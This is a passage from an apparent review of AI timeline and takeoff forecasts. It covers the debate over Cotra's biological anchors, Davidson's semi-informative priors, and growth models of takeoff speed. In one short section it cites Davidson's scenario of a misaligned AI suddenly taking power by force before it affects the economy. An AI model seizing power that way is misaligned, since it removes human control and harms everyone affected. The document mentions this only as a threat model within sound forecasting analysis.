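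The other defence was that new methods tend to appear once computers can support them. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and MIRI, pointed out that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few orders. He inferred that hardware drove more of the progress, partly by letting researchers run more experiments. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether he believed that a 1960s chatbot could compete with GPT-3 on a big enough machine. Mark Xu suggested that each method has a range in which extra computation helps, after which the returns collapse. He added that a new method may be only slightly better within the older method's range but keeps improving beyond it.

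Christiano had some evidence from chess. With modern software, a competitor could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about one-fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. Modern hardware running the old software would have cut the budget by a factor of far more than a thousand. By this measure hardware mattered more, and the fiftyfold gain from software over twenty years amounts to halving the required budget about every three and a half years, which is slower than Cotra assumed. But Christiano noted that software matters more if the goal is to match the best programs of 2015, because 1995 software can't play that well on any realistic machine.

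The two chess measurements explain much of the disagreement. Cotra's halving times describe how quickly the compute needed for a known result falls, while Yudkowsky meant results that the old method couldn't reach. Xu's picture reconciles the two views if a new method always appears before the old one stops improving. Kosoy found that suspicious and asked why very different algorithms should all lie on one smooth curve. Chess is a single game with one clear score, so it can't answer her question for AI in general.

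### What the objection does to a gradual takeoff

Yudkowsky accepted smooth inputs for hardware but not for algorithms. He also rejected smooth response, at least for the technology of the day. He suspected that models built like GPT-3 would level off not far beyond GPT-3's ability, however large they became. He hardly discussed early impact in the essay, although he had attacked it in his debate with Christiano a few weeks before.

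Ray Kurzweil had forecast human-equivalent AI for 2023 but continued his hardware trend unchanged for decades afterwards. According to one anecdote, Yudkowsky asked him in about 2004 why thousands of fast artificial researchers wouldn't speed the trend up, and Kurzweil answered that they were what would keep it on track. Yudkowsky's objection is a good one, but it is weaker against Cotra, who needed her trends to hold only until the first transformative model.

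In the previous section's worked example, a developer can first afford the medium-horizon training run in 2045. In 2030, the run needs about 140,000 times as much computation as the developer can afford. Suppose a paradigm shift that year produces a method that needs 30,000 times less computation than the best one known before. The run would then need about five times as much as the developer can afford, and ordinary growth in budgets and hardware would close that gap by late 2032.

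The breakthrough moves the date by about twelve years, but its effect on the time spent approaching the threshold matters more for takeoff. On the steady path, developers spend fifteen years getting closer to the threshold and may sell increasingly useful systems along the way. After the breakthrough, they have less than three years. This doesn't prove that takeoff would be sudden, since a breakthrough could also yield many intermediate products, but it removes the long period of gradual progress that a reader might have inferred from the compute curves.

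### Why a bound can survive a surprise

Karnofsky's main reply was that Cotra had never assumed that developers would use the deep learning of 2020. Her report has a section on transformative AI arriving by another route. She argued that by the time one workable route is affordable, somebody will probably have taken it or a cheaper one. The calculation therefore gives a soft upper limit on the arrival date.

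Shortly before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, had already set out this way of reading the report. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI through a single enormous run of trial and error, and he expected obstacles besides computation, such as finding suitable training data. What he took from the model was a set of limits on reasonable opinion:

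| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's own probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two-thirds | one-third to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and that by 2100 they could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if AI weren't transformative by 2060, and significantly surprised if it still weren't by 2100.

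The possibility of a breakthrough can move a median estimate earlier, but it leaves an upper bound true. If a known route will work by 2045, "by 2045 at the latest" remains true even if a route that needs less compute is discovered in 2030. A median should have equal chances on either side, so it has to account for every way of arriving early. Suppose the known route has a 50% chance of succeeding by 2050, and some unmodelled route has an independent 30% chance of succeeding by then. The combined chance is 65%, so the median falls before 2050.

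A bound also doesn't require algorithms to improve steadily. If they never improved, the developer in the worked example could afford only about 1/75 of the run in 2050. It could afford the whole run in the mid-2060s if hardware stayed on trend and its budget grew only as fast as the economy.

The bound holds only if the route works. When Yudkowsky's OpenPhil character raised the idea of a soft upper bound, Yudkowsky replied that nobody knew that this amount of computation, spent in this way, would produce human-level intelligence. The character objected that if the route might fail at any scale, AI could come later than Cotra's date as well as earlier, so Yudkowsky couldn't also claim that her method predictably gives dates that are too late. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice to that" and split his position into two claims, that biological estimates provide very little information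 about the date and that he expected AI sooner for reasons of his own.

He offered one argument for the earlier date in terms the report's readers might accept. Gradient descent, the standard training method, had already reduced the compute required to about ten orders of magnitude below what evolution used, and further discoveries would probably bring it closer to what a single brain uses. He called this a clever argument for people who insisted on using biology, but didn't rely on it himself.

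That left a disagreement about deep learning. Karnofsky thought something not too far from the GPT design would probably suffice, given enough computation and decades of improvements. Neural networks had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly ten years, and he saw no reason to be confident that something else would replace them by 2040. Neither man could prove he was right in 2021, though Astral Codex Ten has since judged that most of the report's challengers were wrong about its assumptions and that its forecast date was too late.

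Karnofsky's defence works better for the bound than for the 2050 median. Cotra recognised that her method was biased towards late dates, but she thought other omissions biased it towards early ones, and she presented the result as a rough central estimate. Yudkowsky's objection therefore still applies to the median, which holds only if the neglected factors happen to cancel out.

Karnofsky also expected narrow AI systems to prove profitable, attract money and attention, and generate user data, all of which developers would use to build broader systems. This is a gradual takeoff, with early impact and some feedback, but none of it comes from the compute model. A reader could therefore accept all of his bounds and still expect the last step to be sudden.

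The bound also depends on hardware continuing to improve, and Nostalgebraist's charge that the model mostly repackages that assumption has some force. A moderate slowdown makes little difference. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every three and a half years, closer to the recent rate, instead of every two and a half, the crossing in the worked example moves from 2045 to 2049. *Biological Anchors* reports a run of Cotra's full spreadsheet that combined the slower hardware rate with smaller budgets, faster algorithmic progress and different weights on the anchors, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of those changes offset each other, so the small shift is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Yudkowsky granted the hardware trend, so his dispute with Karnofsky did not test the assumption that Nostalgebraist thought drove most of the model's result.

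### Keeping the framework and changing the numbers

David Roodman had criticised the structure of the model in an April 2020 review, before the draft became public. Cotra took a weighted average of anchors that contradict one another. Roodman argued that if the anchors are all uncertain measurements of the same quantity, she should multiply their probability distributions instead. For two estimates centred on 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ FLOP, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, averaging the distributions gives a standard deviation of 3.6 orders, while multiplying them gives a distribution centred on 10³³ with a standard deviation of 1.4 orders.

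If computation grows steadily, averaging the anchors gives a probability that rises slowly over decades, while multiplying them gives a much steeper rise around one date. Readers of the review objected that multiplying makes no sense because the anchors are competing accounts of what the first transformative AI will be like, so at most one can be right. That seems correct for the three horizon lengths, which can't all describe the same system.

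Roodman preferred a single framework with two levels of training. A network learns from data at the lower level, while researchers search through possible designs at the upper level. Each complete training run is one step of that search, much as one animal's life is one step in evolution. Finding a better method would then also take computation, which fits Shulman's view that new methods follow advances in hardware. Cotra instead modeled algorithmic progress as a separate trend that depends only on the year.

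The framework doesn't determine when transformative AI will arrive, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo showed in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). He asked what developers could have built with the ideas of 2020 if their computers had been twelve orders of magnitude faster. They could have trained a model with about 10³⁵ FLOP, instead of the roughly 10²³ used for GPT-3. Kokotajlo thought that this would probably be enough for transformative AI, while Cotra, by his account, put the chance at about 50%.

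A modest difference in the probability that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough can produce a large difference in near-term probabilities. Suppose a reader gives 10³⁵ an 80% chance of being enough and, knowing that 10²³ wasn't, spreads that 80% evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude between them. The same trends in algorithms, hardware and spending that led to 2045 in the worked example give about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute by 2030, a little over halfway through that range. On these assumptions, the chance of being able to afford transformative AI by 2030 is about 42%, whereas Cotra's full model gives about 10% by 2031.

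One critic objected that examples designed for 10³⁵ FLOP don't show whether a much smaller amount would be enough. Kokotajlo answered that anyone who becomes less confident in the higher requirements has to move that probability somewhere lower. He was right, but his date depends heavily on spreading the probability evenly. Someone who gives the same answer to his question but puts most of the probability just below 10³⁵ gets a much later date.

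Kokotajlo replaced the six anchors with his own probabilities, but he still thought the framework was the best available. Adam Shimi, defending Yudkowsky, replied that even without the biology, the forecaster still has to know how much computation AGI requires. Kokotajlo's hypothetical makes that question easier to discuss but provides little evidence for an answer.

Kokotajlo also agreed with Yudkowsky that halving every two and a half years was too slow. He expected ordinary progress to be even slower, but thought an important new idea about once a decade made the long-run average faster. A smooth curve based on that average can still give a reasonable date several decades ahead. It is much less useful for predicting takeoff, because what happens in the last few years depends on whether one of those ideas arrives during that time.

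## Semi-informative priors: AGI as a series of trials

In his March 2021 report, Davidson set aside the questions Cotra and her critics argued about, which were how much computation advanced AI would take and whether anyone would build it that way. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI as a field, and who has since learned only how much effort went into AI research each year and whether anyone had built AGI. By the end of 2020, this person has been told 64 times that no one has. Davidson asked how likely they should think AGI is by 2036, or by 2100.

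Davidson treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Each year without AGI is some evidence that the chance is low.

### Why the rule of succession fails

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for the similar problem of estimating how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, if you know only that it has risen every day so far. He began by treating every chance between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then updated on each observation. This amounts to adding two imaginary observations to the record, one success and one failure. With 64 real failures to build AGI, the record contains one success in 66 trials, so the chance for 2021 is 1/66. The chance by 2036 is 20%.

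Davidson rejects this rule because it is too optimistic about the first years of AI research. In 1956, before any real failures, the record consists of one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the rule gives the first year of research a 50% chance of producing AGI and the first ten years a 91% chance. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and this optimism also inflates the figure for 2036. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length. It rises to 99% if a trial lasts a month and falls to 83% if it lasts two years.

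### Four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's way of updating but let the forecaster choose four inputs:

- *First-trial probability* is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2, and Davidson's central value for a calendar year is 1/300.
- *Virtual successes* are the imaginary successes in the starting record. The more there are, the less the forecaster's estimate moves after a failure. Starting from 1/100, fifty failures lower the estimate to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, to 1/150 with one, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson found the updates most reasonable with one.
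- *Start time* is the date from which failures count, usually 1956.
- *Trial definition* is what counts as one attempt, such as a year or a certain increase in research effort or computation.

The first-trial probability affects the result most and is the hardest to estimate. Davidson looked at 11 cases in which a serious scientific field achieved something comparably ambitious, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he conservatively gave AGI a 25% chance in its first century, which corresponds to 1/300. He thought his best data were on notable open conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about 1/170 a year, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He also reasoned that technology had transformed work and society perhaps twice in history, which suggested a value below 1/130. He considered all these arguments weak and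 settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He called the result "semi-informative" because it uses this rough historical information but nothing about how AI works.

### The calculation by hand

With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is the same as a starting record of one success and 299 failures. After *n* real failures, the record has one success in 300 + *n* trials. Writing *f* for the first-trial probability, the general rule is

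chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (1/*f* + *n*).

After 64 failures, this gives 1/364 for 2021, or about 0.27%. If 2021 passes without AGI, the chance for 2022 is 1/365, and so on. The chance that all sixteen trials up to 2036 fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958.

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so only the first numerator and the last denominator remain. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 4%. Over the eighty trials to 2100, the product is 363/443, so the chance of AGI is 18%.

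| First-trial probability | First 100 years, as judged in 1956 | By 2036, with no AGI by 2020 | By 2100, with no AGI by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 55% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 41% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 9% | 33% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4% | 18% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% | 7% |

Davidson thought sceptics overlooked that, under the formula, failure barely lowers an estimate that started low. Someone who started at 1/1000 has moved only to 1/1064 after 64 years of failure. So a person who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 can't justify that number by citing decades of failure. They must have believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries. The same failures lower an optimist's estimate much more, for example from 1/2 to 1/66.

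Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the report, mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%. That is roughly the probability of AGI by 2036 that he gets when each trial is a calendar year. A first-trial probability of 4% would raise it to about 15%.

### Counting effort instead of years

Davidson's overall estimate for 2036 is 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. This is about double the result worked out by hand, because he also used trial definitions that reflect how fast the field was growing.

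One definition counts each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial. To set the odds, Davidson assumed that the calendar-year model was right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year. At that rate, a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a field growing at 4.3%, so the 64 past failures become about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40 trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. Faster growth adds both past failures and future trials, but the near-term chance still rises because the 299 imaginary failures stay the same.

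The other definition counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system as a trial. Davidson guessed that five doublings of computation were equivalent to about one doubling of research effort. He took his forecast of falling hardware prices from Cotra's draft. The probability of AGI by 2036 was 7% if the largest training run by then had a budget of $100 million, and 13% if it had a budget of $100 billion.

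He then averaged these results with three other calculations based on Carlsmith's and Cotra's biological estimates, which raised the figure for computation to 15%. Two of these three calculations start counting trials only at about 10²¹ FLOP, the amount of computation a brain performs in two weeks. AI developers had passed that level only recently, so almost none of the failures since 1956 count against AGI in those two calculations. The highest of Davidson's three central estimates depends partly on Cotra's numbers, so it can't independently support her forecast.

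To combine the models, Davidson gave 30% weight to each trial definition and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight away from any model that had assigned a high probability to AGI by 2020. With this update, a higher first-trial probability can lower the forecast. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses the calendar-year model. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. With 1/10, it is only 5.9%, because the long run of failures is then stronger evidence that AGI is impossible.

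Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2100 is 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. This is close to the 18% from the hand calculation partly by coincidence, since growing effort raises the estimate and the possibility that AGI is impossible lowers it. Cotra's model gives transformative AI nearly an 80% chance by the same date, though the two reports forecast different things and used different evidence. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* who had some contact with Open Philanthropy at the time recalled that Davidson's report implied significantly longer timelines than Cotra's, and Davidson's median does fall after 2100.

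### Partial progress doesn't count

Davidson's isolated forecaster would give AGI the same probability in a 2020 where AI had no practical uses as in one where it did nine-tenths of all office work, provided that the history of research effort was the same and nobody had built AGI in either. Unlike Cotra's model, which measures how far the largest affordable training run falls short of a requirement, Davidson's has no measure of the distance to AGI. AGI is absent after one trial and present after the next, and the model is equally compatible with a gradual takeoff and a sudden one.

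The jump comes from recording each outcome as a plain yes or no, not from the division into separate trials. Davidson calculated with increases of 0.01% in research effort instead of 1%, and even smaller steps didn't change his results.

Davidson assumed that the inputs would change smoothly, with the number of researchers continuing to grow at a constant rate to 2036 and hardware prices continuing to fall. He justified the researcher-based trials with an economic model of research, in which the general level of AI technology rises smoothly with total effort and each 1% rise in that level has the same chance of producing AGI. This resembles the smooth response assumption, but the level of technology in the model doesn't correspond to anything an AI system can do. Davidson used it only to justify his definition of a trial, not in the calculation that followed.

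The model reflects AI's early impact only indirectly. Davidson thought a $100 billion training run was plausible only if earlier investments had shown promising and profitable results. His higher budget, like the upper part of Cotra's spending curve, therefore depends on useful AI that the model doesn't describe. The model also has no research feedback, because he fixed the growth rates in advance.

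One of Davidson's variations shows how much partial progress could matter. It assumes that AGI requires several independent achievements and applies Laplace's rule to each. If one is still missing in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. If three are missing, all three have to arrive by then, and the chance falls to 0.8%. The isolated forecaster doesn't know how many achievements remain, even though the difference between one and three changes the forecast by a factor of 25.

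Davidson put this calculation in an appendix because it requires controversial judgements about the state of AI. His main text treats the number of remaining parts as unknown. There, requiring two parts raises his calendar-year estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%. The estimate rises because he held the chance of success in the first century fixed. Requiring two parts makes early success less likely, so more of that probability falls in later decades.

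The independence assumption is strong. Even if researchers had easily solved 997 of 1,000 parts, the model would treat the last three as no easier than before. A forecaster who knew that several hard problems remained would have good reason to give an estimate well below Davidson's 8%, and one who knew that only a small gap remained could give one well above it.

### What counts as a trial?

A LessWrong commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called any conclusions from the model worthless. The commenter saw no clear meaning in a "first trial", and no reason why its chance of success should be related to the chance decades later. The commenter argued that the earliest attempts at any particular invention have almost no chance, but people gradually assemble what they need until success is nearly inevitable. The commenter also noted that an outcome might be AGI to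 some degree, which a yes-or-no trial can't record.

Another commenter defended the model with Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison tested thousands of plant materials, each with about the same small chance of working, so he would have succeeded earlier if he had tried carbonised cotton earlier. The critic replied that Edison's search came at the end of a much longer process. Ancient Greek inventors could not have made an electric light however many materials they tried. Humphry Davy made a short-lived one in the early 19th century, and dozens of designs followed, some with narrow commercial uses, before Edison's cheaper and longer-lasting bulb went into mass production.

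The critic has the stronger argument. A constant chance per trial is reasonable for a short search with known methods, but not for the whole history of an invention. The light bulb also had a run of weaker versions that people could use, which someone who recorded only whether Edison's bulb existed yet would have missed. Its history therefore looks more like a gradual takeoff than a series of all-or-nothing trials.

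Davidson accepted that a constant chance is unrealistic. His model makes 1957 a likelier year for AGI than 1970, which he found implausible. He replied that the forecast depends much more on the inputs than on the assumption of repeated trials. When he simulated a process with several steps in sequence, its yearly chance of success started much lower but came within a factor of two of the simple model's after about fifty years. The two agree only because the simulation also leaves open how many steps remain. His reply is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it doesn't address the complaint about partial progress.

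The economist Robin Hanson raised a problem of presentation in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), written while the report was a draft. He contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with ones that scatter them through the text. In Davidson's model, the choice of trial definition raises the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 15%, so a reader who skips the reasons for that choice misses much of what determines the estimate.

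### A starting point to update

Davidson's main defence is that he meant the result as a probability to hold before looking at AI itself, not as a final forecast. The forecaster should then adjust it for everything the isolated person doesn't know. He said that the model's near-term probabilities were too high because AI systems in 2020 were clearly far from AGI. If a forecaster rules out AGI before the end of 2025, the central estimate for AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%.

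An upper limit on the date is hard to add this way, because Davidson's model spreads some probability over extremely long waits. Karnofsky read Cotra's report as setting a soft limit of this kind. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ FLOP and 90% sure that 10⁴⁰ would be enough. If each factor of ten is one trial, the model puts the chance of AGI by 10²³ FLOP above 50%, and GPT-3's training had already used more than that. Davidson recommended a different distribution for anyone who has a limit in mind.

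Davidson expected other evidence to raise the estimate. Surveys of AI researchers and Cotra's draft both gave higher probabilities for the coming decades. The evidence from economic history was mixed. American income per person had grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which was evidence against a technology that would break the trend. But several models of world output over much longer periods predicted a large acceleration during the 21st century, and he planned a separate report to weigh the two.

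## Economic growth models and the speed of an AI transition

American income per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year. If that is a good guide to the world economy until 2100, AI won't transform growth this century. Over the past 12,000 years, however, growth has become roughly a hundred times faster. Roodman (2020) studied this longer record in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Davidson (2021) tried to explain why the two records differ and how AI would affect growth.

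### A curve through twelve thousand years

Roodman's estimates of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, begin in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on about $400 each. That puts GWP at $1.6 billion, compared with $74 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. GWP last doubled between 2000 and 2019, but the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years.

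Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, so it can't produce this pattern. Roodman instead used an equation in which growth depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*^*b*

Here *y* is GWP, *s* is a constant that sets the overall pace, and *b* measures how strongly growth responds to size. If *b* is zero, growth is exponential. If *b* is positive, growth is *hyperbolic*, which means that each doubling takes less time than the last. The solution is

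*y* = 1 / (*s* × *b* × (*T* − *t*))^(1/*b*)

where *t* is the current date and *T* is the date on which output becomes infinite. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and, evidently as a joke, put *T* on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 at 2.1% a year and has since halved.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added randomness. Informally, the equation becomes

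growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*^*b* + δ + ε

where δ is a steady gain or loss that doesn't depend on the size of the economy, such as depreciation, and ε is a random shock at each instant. The exact version uses mathematics closely related to the formulas for pricing stock options. Shocks have lasting effects, because a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. Roodman simulated twenty histories starting in 10,000 BCE. In one of them output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't done so by 5000 CE.

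Roodman estimated *b* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make the explosion possible rather than nearly certain. The probability of no explosion is so small because his calculation assumes that the equation has the right form.

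To test the equation, he fitted it to the data up to each date and forecast the next value. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of his forecasts, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The four values since 1990 were all at low percentiles. The equation without shocks or depreciation also overpredicts recent growth. It implies a growth rate of 1/(*b* × (*T* − *t*)), or about 6.5% in 2019, but world output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

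The model also makes a very strict continuity assumption, because it is a diffusion, a random process whose paths can be jagged but never jump. It can therefore produce an industrial revolution only through an unlikely run of good luck. AI doesn't appear in the equation, although Roodman thought it the most plausible cause of a future explosion. He took the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable. The time new inventions take to spread is enough to keep actual output finite. When he added natural resources to a related model and let growth exhaust them, the explosion turned into a collapse.

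### Why growth sped up and then levelled off

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines *explosive growth* as growth of gross world product above 30% a year, a rate at which output doubles in about two and a half years. Davidson used Roodman's model to estimate the first year of such growth and got a median of 2043. But he doubted that the model applied to the modern economy, because one of its main assumptions no longer held.

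The theory behind the model starts from the fact that many factories can use the same design at once. Twice as many workers and factories can make twice as much with the same designs, and if technology doubles as well, output quadruples. Roodman's example economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, investment adds one unit to each input, so output rises to 2 × 2 = 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output to 6 × 6 = 36.

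Growth accelerates this way only if more output leads to more of every input. Davidson calls such inputs *accumulable*. For most of history, people were accumulable because more food let more of them survive, and a larger population had more ideas. From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as the theory predicts.

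Most papers on very long-run growth instead describe a single step up in growth around the industrial revolution. Estimates of ancient output are too rough to show which theory is right. In favour of the ideas theory, Davidson cites Michael Kremer's study of five isolated regions, whose technology levels in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. The chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 120, but five regions is a very small sample. Roodman's poor forecasts for the 19th century support the step theory. Davidson concluded that ideas had probably played an important part and that major structural changes had also happened. The step theory gives less reason to expect AI to accelerate growth, though its supporters would still have to explain why no further step could occur.

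If AI could do people's work, labour would become accumulable again, because companies can use their profits to build more computers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, describe such an economy with two equations:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^β

growth rate of *A* ∝ *I*^λ / *A*^φ

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, and *K* is capital, which now includes the computers that run AI workers. β measures how much output rises with capital. *I* is investment in research, λ measures how strongly that investment speeds up progress, and φ measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. ∝ means "is proportional to". Growth accelerates if β + λ/φ is greater than 1.

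American data suggest that λ/φ is about 0.32. In an economy that needs human workers, β is only about 0.3, so β + λ/φ is well below 1. If AI can do all the work, doubling the capital doubles output, so β is 1 and the sum is 1.32. Growth would accelerate even if β were only 0.7. Growth could therefore explode even if new ideas kept getting harder to find at the recent rate.

*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more, with an unstable central estimate of about 25%. The 10% combines a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives early enough with a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows. Davidson put the probability of stagnation, in which the economy is doubling only about every 50 years by the end of the century, at 25% or more, with a central estimate of about 40%. Without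 AI to do research, slower population growth would mean slower growth in the number of people looking for new ideas.

Tom Davidson mainly wanted to know whether economics gave a strong reason to reject Cotra's forecast of transformative AI, and he concluded that it didn't. In the best survey he found, economists expected income per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, and their answers implied almost no chance of 30% annual growth. But the survey showed them only 20th-century growth rates and didn't mention AI.

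### How the exponent sets the speed

Roodman's equation also shows how a smooth process can produce either a gradual or a fast takeoff. Leaving out the shocks and depreciation, the time output takes to double from any level *y* is

(1 − 1/2^*b*) / (*s* × *b* × *y*^*b*)

The next doubling starts from 2*y*, which makes the denominator 2^*b* times larger, so each doubling takes 1/2^*b* as long as the one before. Doubling times halve if *b* is 1 and fall to a quarter if *b* is 2. The full *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson 2023) calls a takeoff slow if the ratio between successive doubling times is 2 or less and fast if it is 4 or more.

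The table applies this rule to an economy that starts with a doubling time of 24 years.

| Exponent *b* | Successive doubling times in years | Total years until output is infinite | Years for growth to rise from 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Roodman's estimate) | 24, 16, 11, 7.6, 5.2, 3.6, 2.4, 1.7 … | 76 | 27 |
| 1 | 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … | 48 | 15 |
| 2 | 24, 6, 1.5, 0.4 … | 32 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 24, 3, 0.4 … | 27 | 5 |

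Christiano's test counts a takeoff as slow if output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. The boundary between slow and fast is at *b* = 2, where the four-year doubling ends just as the one-year doubling begins. With *b* = 1, the four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins. With *b* = 3, the one-year doubling begins before the four-year doubling ends, so the takeoff counts as fast. Output grows continuously in all three cases, and whether the takeoff counts as fast depends only on the exponent.

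Davidson calculated past ratios from Roodman's data. The doubling times in this table are based on the average growth rate in each period, which may contain more or less than one full doubling.

| Period | Doubling time in years | Previous doubling time divided by this one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 BCE–1100 | 1,055 | 0.5 |
| 1100–1500 | 539 | 2.0 |
| 1500–1820 | 223 | 2.4 |
| 1820–1870 | 83 | 2.7 |
| 1870–1913 | 33 | 2.5 |
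| 1913–1940 | 31 | 1.1 |
| 1940–1962 | 26 | 1.2 |
| 1962–1977 | 15 | 1.7 |
| 1977–2000 | 23 | 0.7 |
| 2000–2019 | 19 | 1.2 |

From 1100 to 1913 the ratios were between 2 and 3, and since then they have all been below 2. The earlier ratios correspond on average to an exponent of about 1.25, and the later ones to about 0.16. Roodman's 0.55 is a compromise across the whole record and describes neither period well. Even the industrial revolution was not a fast takeoff by Davidson's standard. The best candidate is the agricultural revolution, for which AI Impacts found a ratio above 4 plausible, but the evidence from that period is very poor.

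Davidson's best guess for AI was that a couple of ratios would be 3 or 4 and that later ones would settle slightly below 2. He gave more than a 20% chance to a ratio above 8, but also thought it plausible that every ratio would be below 2. A single exponent can't produce a sequence that starts fast and then becomes more gradual, but such a sequence could occur if the arrival of AI workers changed the equation.

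Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that hardware with the computing power of a human brain would cost about $15,000. If such a machine could replace an average worker and the economy invested a fifth of its income, output would grow by more than 30% a year even with no technological progress. If growth went straight from 3% to 30%, the economy's doubling time would fall from 23 years to 2.6, a factor of about 9. But if matching a brain took ten times as much computation, they thought explosive growth unlikely at current hardware prices.

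After that change, the feedback from research is much weaker. Suppose fixed shares of income go to capital and research, β and λ are both 1, and φ is 3.1, which gives the estimated λ/φ of 0.32. The growth rate eventually becomes proportional to output to the power 0.24, so each doubling takes about 84% as long as the one before. In this model, a sudden takeoff would have to come from AI replacing workers quickly. But the model assumes the replacement, so it can't predict how long that would take.

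### Danger can come before growth

Kokotajlo objected to measuring takeoff by world output because AI could become dangerous before it had much effect on the economy. Davidson partly accepted this in the *Takeoff speeds report*. He called economic measures "lagging indicators" of what AI can do, and he distinguished how fast AI's abilities improve from how fast its effects spread. In his extreme example, regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy until a misaligned system suddenly takes power by force, so world output would give no warning.

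Output can also understate AI's abilities because it depends on physical inputs. Building a house takes materials and equipment, however many AI systems work on the design. In Davidson's growth model, even an infinite amount of cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stay fixed. He therefore made AI's abilities his main measure and kept output as a second one, because output tends to go together with military power, technological progress and the world's total productive capacity.

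Kokotajlo's objection doesn't affect how doubling times are derived, but it limits what anyone can infer from them. Economic growth gives advance warning of dangerous AI only if AI substantially affects the economy before it becomes dangerous, which Yudkowsky denies.

In the growth report, Davidson considered the related objection that AI should speed up some sectors before others, yet no sector was growing explosively. He thought this counted mainly against explosive growth before 2050. His inference assumes that AI would have an early economic impact, as did Cotra's inference from the lack of profitable AI in 2020.

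### Benjamin Jones on bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones, an economist who had written about AI and growth, reviewed Davidson's report in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*. He thought 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that since growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it could do so again. Jones replied that such ratios depend too much on the starting figure. If ancient growth was 0.03%, the past rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. History clearly shows only that growth can increase by about three percentage points.

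Davidson conceded some of this but imagined two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3%. It later did, so the economist who argued from ratios would have been right and the one who argued from percentage points wrong. His example is a good reason not to rule out 30% growth, but it gives no evidence that the next increase will be as large.

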